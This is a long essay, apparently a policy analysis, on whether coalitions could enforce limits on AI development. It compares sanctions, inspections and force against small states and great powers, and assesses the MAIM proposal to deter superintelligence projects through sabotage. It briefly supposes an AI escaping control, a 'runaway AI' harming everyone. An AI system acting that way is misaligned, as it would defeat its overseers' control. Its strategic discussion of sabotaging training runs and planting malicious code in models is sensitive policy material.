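Pressure is more likely to work on a state that depends on the country applying it. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked better when the target did more of its trade with the sanctioning country, and when the two had been on good terms beforehand. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) offers an explanation for why good relations help. Governments are most eager to sanction their enemies, but an enemy resists because any concession could weaken it in the next dispute, while a friend worries less about that. The UAE fits this pattern well, since it already relied on the United States for its security.

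Other countries can undo the effect of sanctions by trading with the target. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) finds that sanctions fail much more often when third countries support the target with trade or aid. A coalition enforcing AI limits would therefore have to persuade the target's main trading partners to take part.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq faced the harshest combination of sanctions, inspections and force of any state in recent decades. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it, but Iraq stayed until an American-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. The Council then required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq could not freely export oil until it had done so.

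The inspectors in Iraq found a nuclear programme far larger than foreign intelligence agencies had realised. Over the next seven years they supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, about 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Yet Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, despite inspectors' sweeping rights of access over the previous four years.

In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. No inspector returned for almost four years. American and British intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons, and this was the main public argument for invading in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

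Coercion of Iraq had worked for about twelve years, but the governments applying it did not know that. Iraq had little reason to help them find out. American officials had suggested that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, so full cooperation might have brought no relief. Saddam also wanted Iran to remain unsure about Iraq's weapons.

Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, while the government collected about $11 billion in illicit income, by the Survey Group's estimate. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the war that followed the invasion.

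A state accused of secret AI work could end up in Iraq's position, since it could not easily prove that it had no hidden copy of a model. A coalition that wants such a state to comply needs to decide in advance what evidence will be enough, and then lift the sanctions once the state provides it.

### Iran and the June 2025 strikes

Sanctions hit Iran hardest after 2011. The European Union stopped buying its oil, and the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they kept handling Iranian oil payments. Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

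Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and agreed to enrich no further than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

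The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. An AI treaty could include the same "snapback" for use against small states, as long as the great powers agreed to it beforehand.

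Iran kept to the limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, about a year after the United States left the deal. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on June 22. The strikes did severe damage. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later suggested up to two years. But Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify where its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

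The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. This time the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries roughly a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply. The International Energy Agency called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but its position on the strait let it make the war very expensive for others.

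The negotiated limits held for about three and a half years. The bombing delayed the programme for less time than that, as far as anyone can tell, and left the attackers knowing much less about it.

Force might work better against a data centre than against Iran's nuclear programme in some ways. Iran built one of its enrichment plants deep inside a mountain, whereas a large data centre is usually above ground and needs a lot of power and cooling. Iran can also make its own centrifuges, but a dependent state cannot make advanced chips and might need years to replace those it lost if the coalition also stopped smuggling.

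Timing is a bigger problem than it is with uranium, though. A strike would have to come before the training run finished, perhaps within a month. If it came later, someone might already have taken a copy of the model out of the building, and the coalition would have destroyed only the chips.

### Protectors and indispensable suppliers

A small state can resist all of these measures if a stronger one helps it. China bought most of the oil that Iran exported under the renewed American sanctions, which kept the Iranian government solvent. Huawei could provide similar help by selling AI chips to states that Nvidia is not allowed to supply.

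This is why China's participation matters for enforcement against other states. Scher and colleagues seem right that, on chips, the United States and China together could bring in most other states. G42 had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and under a joint embargo it would have had neither. If China stayed outside, an American embargo would mostly send buyers to Huawei.

Some small countries are also hard to coerce because other countries depend on them. The Netherlands has only about 18 million people, but no company outside it can replace ASML. If the Dutch government responded to sanctions by stopping ASML's exports and repairs, TSMC's most advanced plants would gradually run into trouble. Taiwan has even more leverage, because an embargo or an attack that closed those plants would cut off most of the world's AI chips. An AI coalition might not mind fewer AI chips, but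 TSMC also makes the processors in phones and ordinary computers, so its closure would be an economic disaster.

Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is immune to pressure. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California, and the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let it sell those machines to China, largely because of American pressure. China has leverage too. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch suspended their order within weeks. Taiwan depends on American weapons and would depend on American help in a war.

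Both would probably get a say in the terms of an AI treaty because of their positions in the supply chain. Larger countries without such a position may have less say. Under the American rule of November 2026, companies in Brazil and Indonesia, which each have more than 200 million people, need the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, just as companies in Singapore do.

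## Why the same measures fail against great powers

A coalition enforcing an AI limit has to detect a violation, prove it, agree on a response, impose a penalty and withstand retaliation. A great power can escape by making any one of these steps fail. The Soviet Union, the United States, China and Russia have each done this since the 1970s, often over issues that probably mattered less to them than a lead in AI would.

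### Secret weapons in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments chosen to keep the official text of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Soviet leaders considered the agreement worthless and did not believe that the United States had given up its own biological weapons. In 1973 and 1974 they set up an organisation, Biopreparat, to develop new biological weapons.

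Biopreparat looked like a civilian biotechnology business, but civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. About 15,000 more people worked in the defence ministry's own laboratories.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, giving Western governments a strong clue that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States publicly accused Moscow of a breach, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive. But formal complaints under the convention went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the United States never filed one, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. By 1984 an official American report had accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme, according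 to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, but the programme continued.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, and a British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Western experts never got into the military laboratories. Iraq had to let inspectors in after it lost a war, but nobody could impose such inspections on the Soviet Union.

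A great power can also keep detection weak by rejecting stronger rules. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States turned down a verification scheme for the convention because inspectors might learn companies' secrets.

The convention's complaint procedure has hardly been more useful since. In October 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate alleged military biological activities in Ukraine involving the United States. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls the request unprecedented and says Council members found the evidence unconvincing. Only China voted with Russia. The United States voted on the request although it was one of the accused. Even a successful request might have achieved little, because states have never agreed on how such an investigation should work, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

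A frontier data centre is easier to spot by satellite than a germ laboratory, but a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are computing. The United States and China have many legitimate data centres, and either could hide a forbidden job in one of them, much as the Soviet organisation Biopreparat hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. A small state with a single large data centre would find such a job much harder to hide.

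### Nuclear inspections by invitation

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the same five countries that hold Security Council vetoes. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check. Liou's *Legally bound* counts 181 states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements in September 2022. These agreements require a state to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the agency to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

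The five nuclear powers have no duty to accept inspections. Each has voluntarily offered the IAEA a list of facilities, from which the agency picks some to inspect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* explains that they made these offers because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The American offer excludes activities with direct national security significance. Nuclear powers can also withdraw material from inspection.

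The IAEA could find Iran in breach, but it cannot make a similar finding about an American or Chinese weapons plant, because the treaty allows those plants and inspectors have no right to enter them.

The treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but nobody verifies that they do. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases without ruling on whether those states had broken the law. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

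States that built nuclear weapons outside the treaty also got lighter inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan let the IAEA check only the particular facilities and materials named in their agreements. By contrast, Guinea-Bissau, which has practically no nuclear industry, accepted a comprehensive agreement in 2022.

An AI treaty could easily have the same weakness. The United States and China might open their commercial data centres to inspectors but leave military ones off the list, and any forbidden training run would then take place in an unlisted data centre. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this on paper because it requires both countries to declare and monitor all their large clusters.

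### Nicaragua's case against the United States

A small state can sometimes get a formal finding against a great power. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its ports and supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction. When the court disagreed, the United States stopped taking part, and in 1985 it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority.

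The International Court of Justice went ahead without the United States and ruled on June 27, 1986. According to the court's summary of *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges held by twelve to three that the United States had unlawfully used force, must stop immediately, and owed Nicaragua reparations. Two days before the ruling, the House of Representatives had voted to give the contras another $100 million.

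Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. On October 28, 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution that called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment but contained no sanctions. Eleven members voted for it and three abstained, according to United Nations records. Six days later the General Assembly made a similar call in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), which passed by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but was not binding.

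The United States never paid, and a later Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim in the early 1990s. The United States had put economic pressure on Nicaragua through a trade embargo since May 1985, but Nicaragua had nothing comparable to withhold.

A state can also block decisions in bodies that work by consensus. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia blocked updates to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. If an AI coalition managed its chip controls through such a group, any member could stop it from adding a new chip to the list.

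### China and the South China Sea ruling

China has shown that a great power does not need a veto to ignore a ruling. In 2013 the Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. China refused to take part. In July 2016 five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on most points. They rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea, and found that it had violated Philippine rights and damaged the marine environment, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026).

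The 2016 South China Sea award is final and binding, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives nobody the job of enforcing it. *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (Gomez, 2026) reports that China dismissed the award as a sham and still defies it. China has also kept its base on Mischief Reef, which the arbitrators found to be in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. The United States blacklisted 24 Chinese companies in 2020 for helping to build China's artificial islands, but this did China very little harm.

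On the tenth anniversary of the South China Sea arbitral award, 14 governments reaffirmed their support for it in a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it does not accept or recognise the award, according to Global Times' *China rejects joint hype over South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026).

The ruling has had some effect on other countries. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* argues that it helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. Indonesia, which was not a party to the case, cited the award in a 2020 diplomatic note. But Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* acknowledges that clashes at sea have become more frequent and forceful since 2016. A formal finding that the United States or China had broken an AI limit might similarly unite other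 states without stopping the violation.

### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies imposed some of the broadest sanctions ever used against a large economy. They acted without the Security Council, where Russia would have vetoed any resolution. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments and restricted sales of advanced technology.

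In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by about 1.4%, and then grew by more than 4% in both 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025, after the central bank raised interest rates to 21% to contain inflation.

These figures understate the sanctions' effect, because GDP includes weapons production as well as civilian output. The US Treasury estimated in late 2023 that Russia's economy was over 5% smaller than forecasters had predicted before the invasion. But Russia did not change its policy. It declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia in September 2022, and at the end of 2025 it was still fighting and demanding land it had failed to capture.

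Russia could hold out partly because other countries kept trading with it. China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying, and trade between Russia and China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024. Russia also partly got around controls on technology. The Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods it needed for weapons were only about 10% below their level before the invasion.

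The sanctioning countries also had to protect their own economies. Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, and prices reached record highs. Fearing a similar shock in oil, the United States and its allies let Russia keep exporting and tried to cap the price it received.

China would be much harder to sanction than Russia because its economy is roughly eight times as large and its factories supply much of the world. It is hard to see who could impose comparable sanctions on the United States, since much of the force of such sanctions comes from the dollar and the American financial system.

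### American chip controls on China

American chip controls are the best evidence that outsiders can hold back a great power. They cover both AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States did not need a court ruling or a UN vote to impose them, and China could not quickly replace what it lost.

The controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest circuits by repeating steps on older machines, which is slow and ruins more chips. Its best technology in 2025 was roughly comparable to what TSMC introduced between 2018 and 2020. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip that year, had about 80% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia was already selling chips more than twice as fast as the H100. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most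 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, but Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips a year.

Chinese AI developers have noticed the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money.

China lags much less in models than in chips. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first comparable reasoning model. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American rules. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models in early December 2026. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap for such open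 models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems may be larger.

China has also accumulated a lot of computing power despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents in all by the end of 2025. With 5% of those, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Even under a perfect embargo from now on, China could therefore break almost any limit that anyone has proposed. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be harder to break, since a run of that size would occupy half the country's chips for a month.

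Washington designed its chip export controls to slow China down. It never offered to lift them in exchange for a Chinese promise to stop AI development at some level, so they are weak evidence about whether such an offer would work. But it is fairly clear that China reacted to losing access by trying to make its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a new chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Washington was by then willing to sell. The more China succeeds in making its own chips, the weaker any future threat to cut it off will be.

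China has retaliated as well. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for everything from cars to missiles. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and a shortage of magnets soon forced Ford to shut a factory in Chicago for a week. In September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October, China announced much wider rare earth controls. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

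### How North Korea got out of reach

North Korea is poor and does almost all its trade with China, so it should have been easy to coerce.

In 1993 the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The next year the Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The United States negotiated instead, and the resulting deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

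For the next decade the Security Council worked much as its founders intended. It imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests, and China and Russia voted for them. The harshest, in 2016 and 2017, banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and other goods. The country's official exports fell by almost 90% in 2018. By then it had tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb, along with missiles that could reach the United States. The sanctions may have helped persuade Kim Jong Un to negotiate. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States lifted most of the sanctions. President Trump refused, and North Korea kept its weapons.

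China never let the pressure threaten the North Korean government's survival, because it feared a collapse on its border. In May 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing further sanctions. Russia had more reason to protect North Korea once it needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, because North Korea could supply it.

On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel, which had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, shut down a month later. Eleven governments then set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

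The sanctions themselves remain in force, because lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia could end the monitoring so easily only because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. An AI treaty should give its inspectors a mandate that does not expire.

North Korea was easiest to coerce before it had a nuclear bomb, although even then its artillery made an attack very risky. A state that secretly trained a powerful AI system might escape coercion in a similar way if the system gave it cyberweapons that other countries feared.

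### Coercion and influence

Coercion means threatening a government with enough harm to make it give up something it wants to keep. A government that nobody can coerce may still change its policy for the sake of trade, money, its reputation or votes at home.

The United States ignored the court's ruling on Nicaragua, but in 1988 Congress refused further military aid to the contras. By then the public knew that American officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the profits to the contras. Mikhail Gorbachev let British and American experts visit Biopreparat after President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher pressed him, at a time when the Soviet Union badly wanted better relations with the West.

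The United States and China have also obeyed trade rulings. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel that the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled illegal, shortly before the European Union was due to impose duties on more than $2 billion of American goods. China ended its export quotas on rare earths in early 2015 after losing a WTO case.

The WTO can do this because it does not depend on the Security Council. If the losing country refuses to comply, the winner can get permission to impose trade penalties. An AI treaty could copy this, but the WTO had no protection against a great power that opposed it. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can now file an appeal that there are no judges to hear.

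Influence is also slow. Congress cut off the contras almost two years after the judgment, and China kept its quotas for nearly three years after the complaint. A forbidden training run might take a month. Influence therefore seems better suited to persuading a great power to join a treaty or accept routine inspections than to stopping a run that has already started.

### Eight states compared

The table compares eight states on the features that mattered most in these cases. The warhead numbers are approximate 2025 stockpiles. Not all of these weapons are ready to use, but the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* cites an estimate that Russia alone had about 1,720 deployed in early 2025.

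| State | UN veto | Warheads | Supply of AI chips | Dependence on trade | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 3,700 | Designs the best chips; Taiwan makes most of them | Low overall, but needs Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths | Very little, unless China acts |
| China | Yes | 600 | Makes its own, years behind the best | Moderate; imports most of its oil | Slow it down by withholding chips and equipment |
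| Russia | Yes | 4,300 | Almost none of its own | Moderate; sells most of its oil to China and India | Withhold chips, if China takes part |
| France | Yes | 290 | Imports them | High, mostly with the rest of the EU | Withhold chips; use economic pressure |
| India | No | 180 | Imports them | Moderate; imports most of its oil | Withhold chips; impose sanctions |
| North Korea | No | 50 | Smuggles them | Almost entirely on China | Whatever China is willing to do |
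| Netherlands | No | None of its own | Imports chips, but makes essential machines for chip factories | Very high | Impose sanctions, at great cost to the chip industry |
| UAE | No | None | Imports them | Very high | Withhold chips, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, use force |

Russia is an unusual case because sanctions have not changed its behavior and nobody can safely attack it, yet it has no good domestic source of AI chips. An embargo that China joined could probably keep Russia from training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but smugglers could still supply enough chips to train one with 10²⁴ FLOP.

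France and India are safe from attack because of their nuclear weapons, but both buy their advanced chips abroad and trade heavily with countries that would probably be in the coalition. France, unlike India, could veto UN sanctions against itself. The veto may matter less than it seems, because the United States can withhold chips from either country without Security Council approval.

No country has nearly as much power over America's chip supply as America has over other countries'. Taiwan could stop most of the supply, but it relies on American help against China. China could cut off rare earths, and in 2025 that leverage got the United States to suspend one export rule for a year. Giving up its most advanced AI would be a much larger concession.

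China's position is the most likely to change. If Huawei and SMIC caught up with Nvidia and TSMC, China would no longer have to fear a chip embargo.

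## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

If the United States broke an AI limit, China could not get a binding decision against it, but Chinese hackers might be able to wreck the training run. In March 2025, three Americans proposed a strategy based on that possibility: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would hold back from a bid for superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could do this without a council vote, so a great power could not use its veto to stop them.

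According to this argument, a country that alone controlled superintelligence might soon have missile defences and cyberweapons good enough to neutralise everyone else's nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. No superpower would wait to find out which would happen. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that promises would not reassure a rival, since Russia would hardly trust the United States to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

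They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but a few months of research at machine speed could give one country a lead that the other never closes.

A rival would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible now because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years.

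Unplanned sabotage could start a war, so the proposal includes measures to keep it limited. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities and avoid fortifying them. Eventually they would let rivals inspect the data centres to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last for some years, while states work out one that is easier to verify.

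### Differences from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. As in the Cold War, both sides stay vulnerable under MAIM, and each has to believe that the other would carry out its threat.

A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM attacks first, while its rival is still building. Mazarr, of the American think tank RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic. Peace held then because a first strike was futile, but MAIM relies on first strikes for enforcement. He also wrote an earlier critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM means preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's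 nuclear programme.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival considers too dangerous |
| Warning | Missile launches are easy to see | Outsiders may miss the decisive advance |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Stops or delays the project |
| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes, to retaliate | No, an anonymous saboteur can deter too |
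| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The rival's ability to reach the project |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows another difference with a formal model. In the model, π is the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V is the value of victory, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the attacker's loss from striking whether or not it succeeds. A strike is worthwhile when πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I, so V must exceed ((1 − π)D + I)/π. If D is 100 and I is negligible, victory must be worth more than 100 when π is 50%, and more than 900 when π is 10%. Well-hidden missiles keep π close to zero, so hardly any victory is worth the risk.

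In the model's AI race, D has no effect on the decision, because a runaway AI would harm the state that waited as well as the state that raced, and waiting would not make the disaster less likely. A government could therefore be terrified of superintelligence and still build it. The threat of sabotage is a way to restore a loss that falls only on the racing state.

### A test of the threat

Suppose a rival detects an attempt in time with probability d, acts on what it has found with probability c, and succeeds in stopping the project with probability s. The chance of being stopped is then d·c·s. If L is the loss from being stopped and G the gain from success, both compared with never having tried, the threat deters the attempt when

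d·c·s × L > (1 − d·c·s) × G

This is the nuclear inequality again, with 1 − d·c·s in place of π and the cost of the attempt counted in L.

In an invented example, a rival has a 70% chance of detecting an attempt, a 50% chance of acting if it does, and a 60% chance of succeeding if it acts. The chance of successful sabotage is then 21%, so the loss has to be about 3.8 times the gain to deter the attempt. If the rival were certain to detect every attempt, the loss would still have to be 2.3 times the gain. If detection stayed at 70% but the rival were certain to act, 1.4 times would be enough.

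Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions here, because a state whose project is destroyed also loses the gain from it. A sanctioned state may keep the AI it has built, so with the same 21% chance of punishment, sanctions would have to cost it 4.8 times the gain to deter it.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, but Delaney estimates similar ones in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The first two alone give 42%, though a six-month delay would not stop the project.

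### Detecting the attempt in time

Jason Ross Arnold challenges the first term, d, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but AI also advances through better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States has at least a dozen labs working on frontier models, several spread over many sites, and each government would have good reason to publish false information about its progress.

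False alarms and missed warnings are both dangerous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack. They might also overlook a new model design until it was too late to respond. Arnold expects a frightened government to act on weak evidence, because missing a real attempt could mean permanent subordination. Its rival would know this and might decide to strike first. Spying could also make matters worse, because an agent sent to learn how far a rival has got can steal its methods too.

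A state's response window is the time it has to respond to a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be plenty of time for sabotage. Arnold worries about a jump that takes days or even minutes, in which case d would be close to zero however good the spies were.

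Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true and fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not raise d.

The red line is hard to monitor. As David Abecassis explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), companies can hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no single day on which a recursion begins. A model trained to write software also gets better at AI research, and its developers cannot reliably predict how much better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already have arrived, given how much engineering AI coding agents do for AI developers, yet nobody has bombed a data centre in response.

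Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid the circularity, the state would have to threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

Abecassis prefers to draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. An earlier line would also delay much useful AI, a delay that MAIM's inventors hoped to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines but think states will need inspections first.

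### Whether the rival would act

A government may detect an attempt and do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was close and would be decisive before they acted against that norm, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would be so sure.

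Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

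The same American policy is a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to consider that. If vague nuclear threats protect the power grid, they may well protect data centres too, which would lower c.

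The United States could deliberately lower c further. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

China also has a reputation for issuing "final warnings" that it does not act on, so American leaders might take a real threat for a bluff. Delaney thinks a series of small attacks could convince them that the threat is real. Those attacks would also warn the United States to improve its defences.

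The RAND critics fear the opposite error, that a state will attack when it shouldn't. Because nobody can tell when the critical moment has arrived, each side would study the other's AI work with near paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government can be both too timid to carry out a justified threat and nervous enough to attack by mistake. Only the timidity lowers c, but the nervousness also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects to be attacked whether or not it crosses the red line gains little by staying behind it.

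### Whether sabotage would work

Covert sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies regularly, so they can return to the last good copy if someone interferes. Abecassis notes that even the Stuxnet cyberattack probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site, and operators can switch it off when an attack begins. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, even after physical strikes.

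A government that expects sabotage can prepare for it by putting data centres underground or splitting a training run between distant sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a lot of money and time, which a country in a race can't easily spare. Delaney adds that a few pieces of hidden malicious code, or just the claim to have planted some, might stop a government from trusting its own models with military work. These are good reasons to expect a delay but weaker reasons to expect a project to end, since a rich state that has already decided to risk sabotage might also be willing to spend the money and time on protecting its project.

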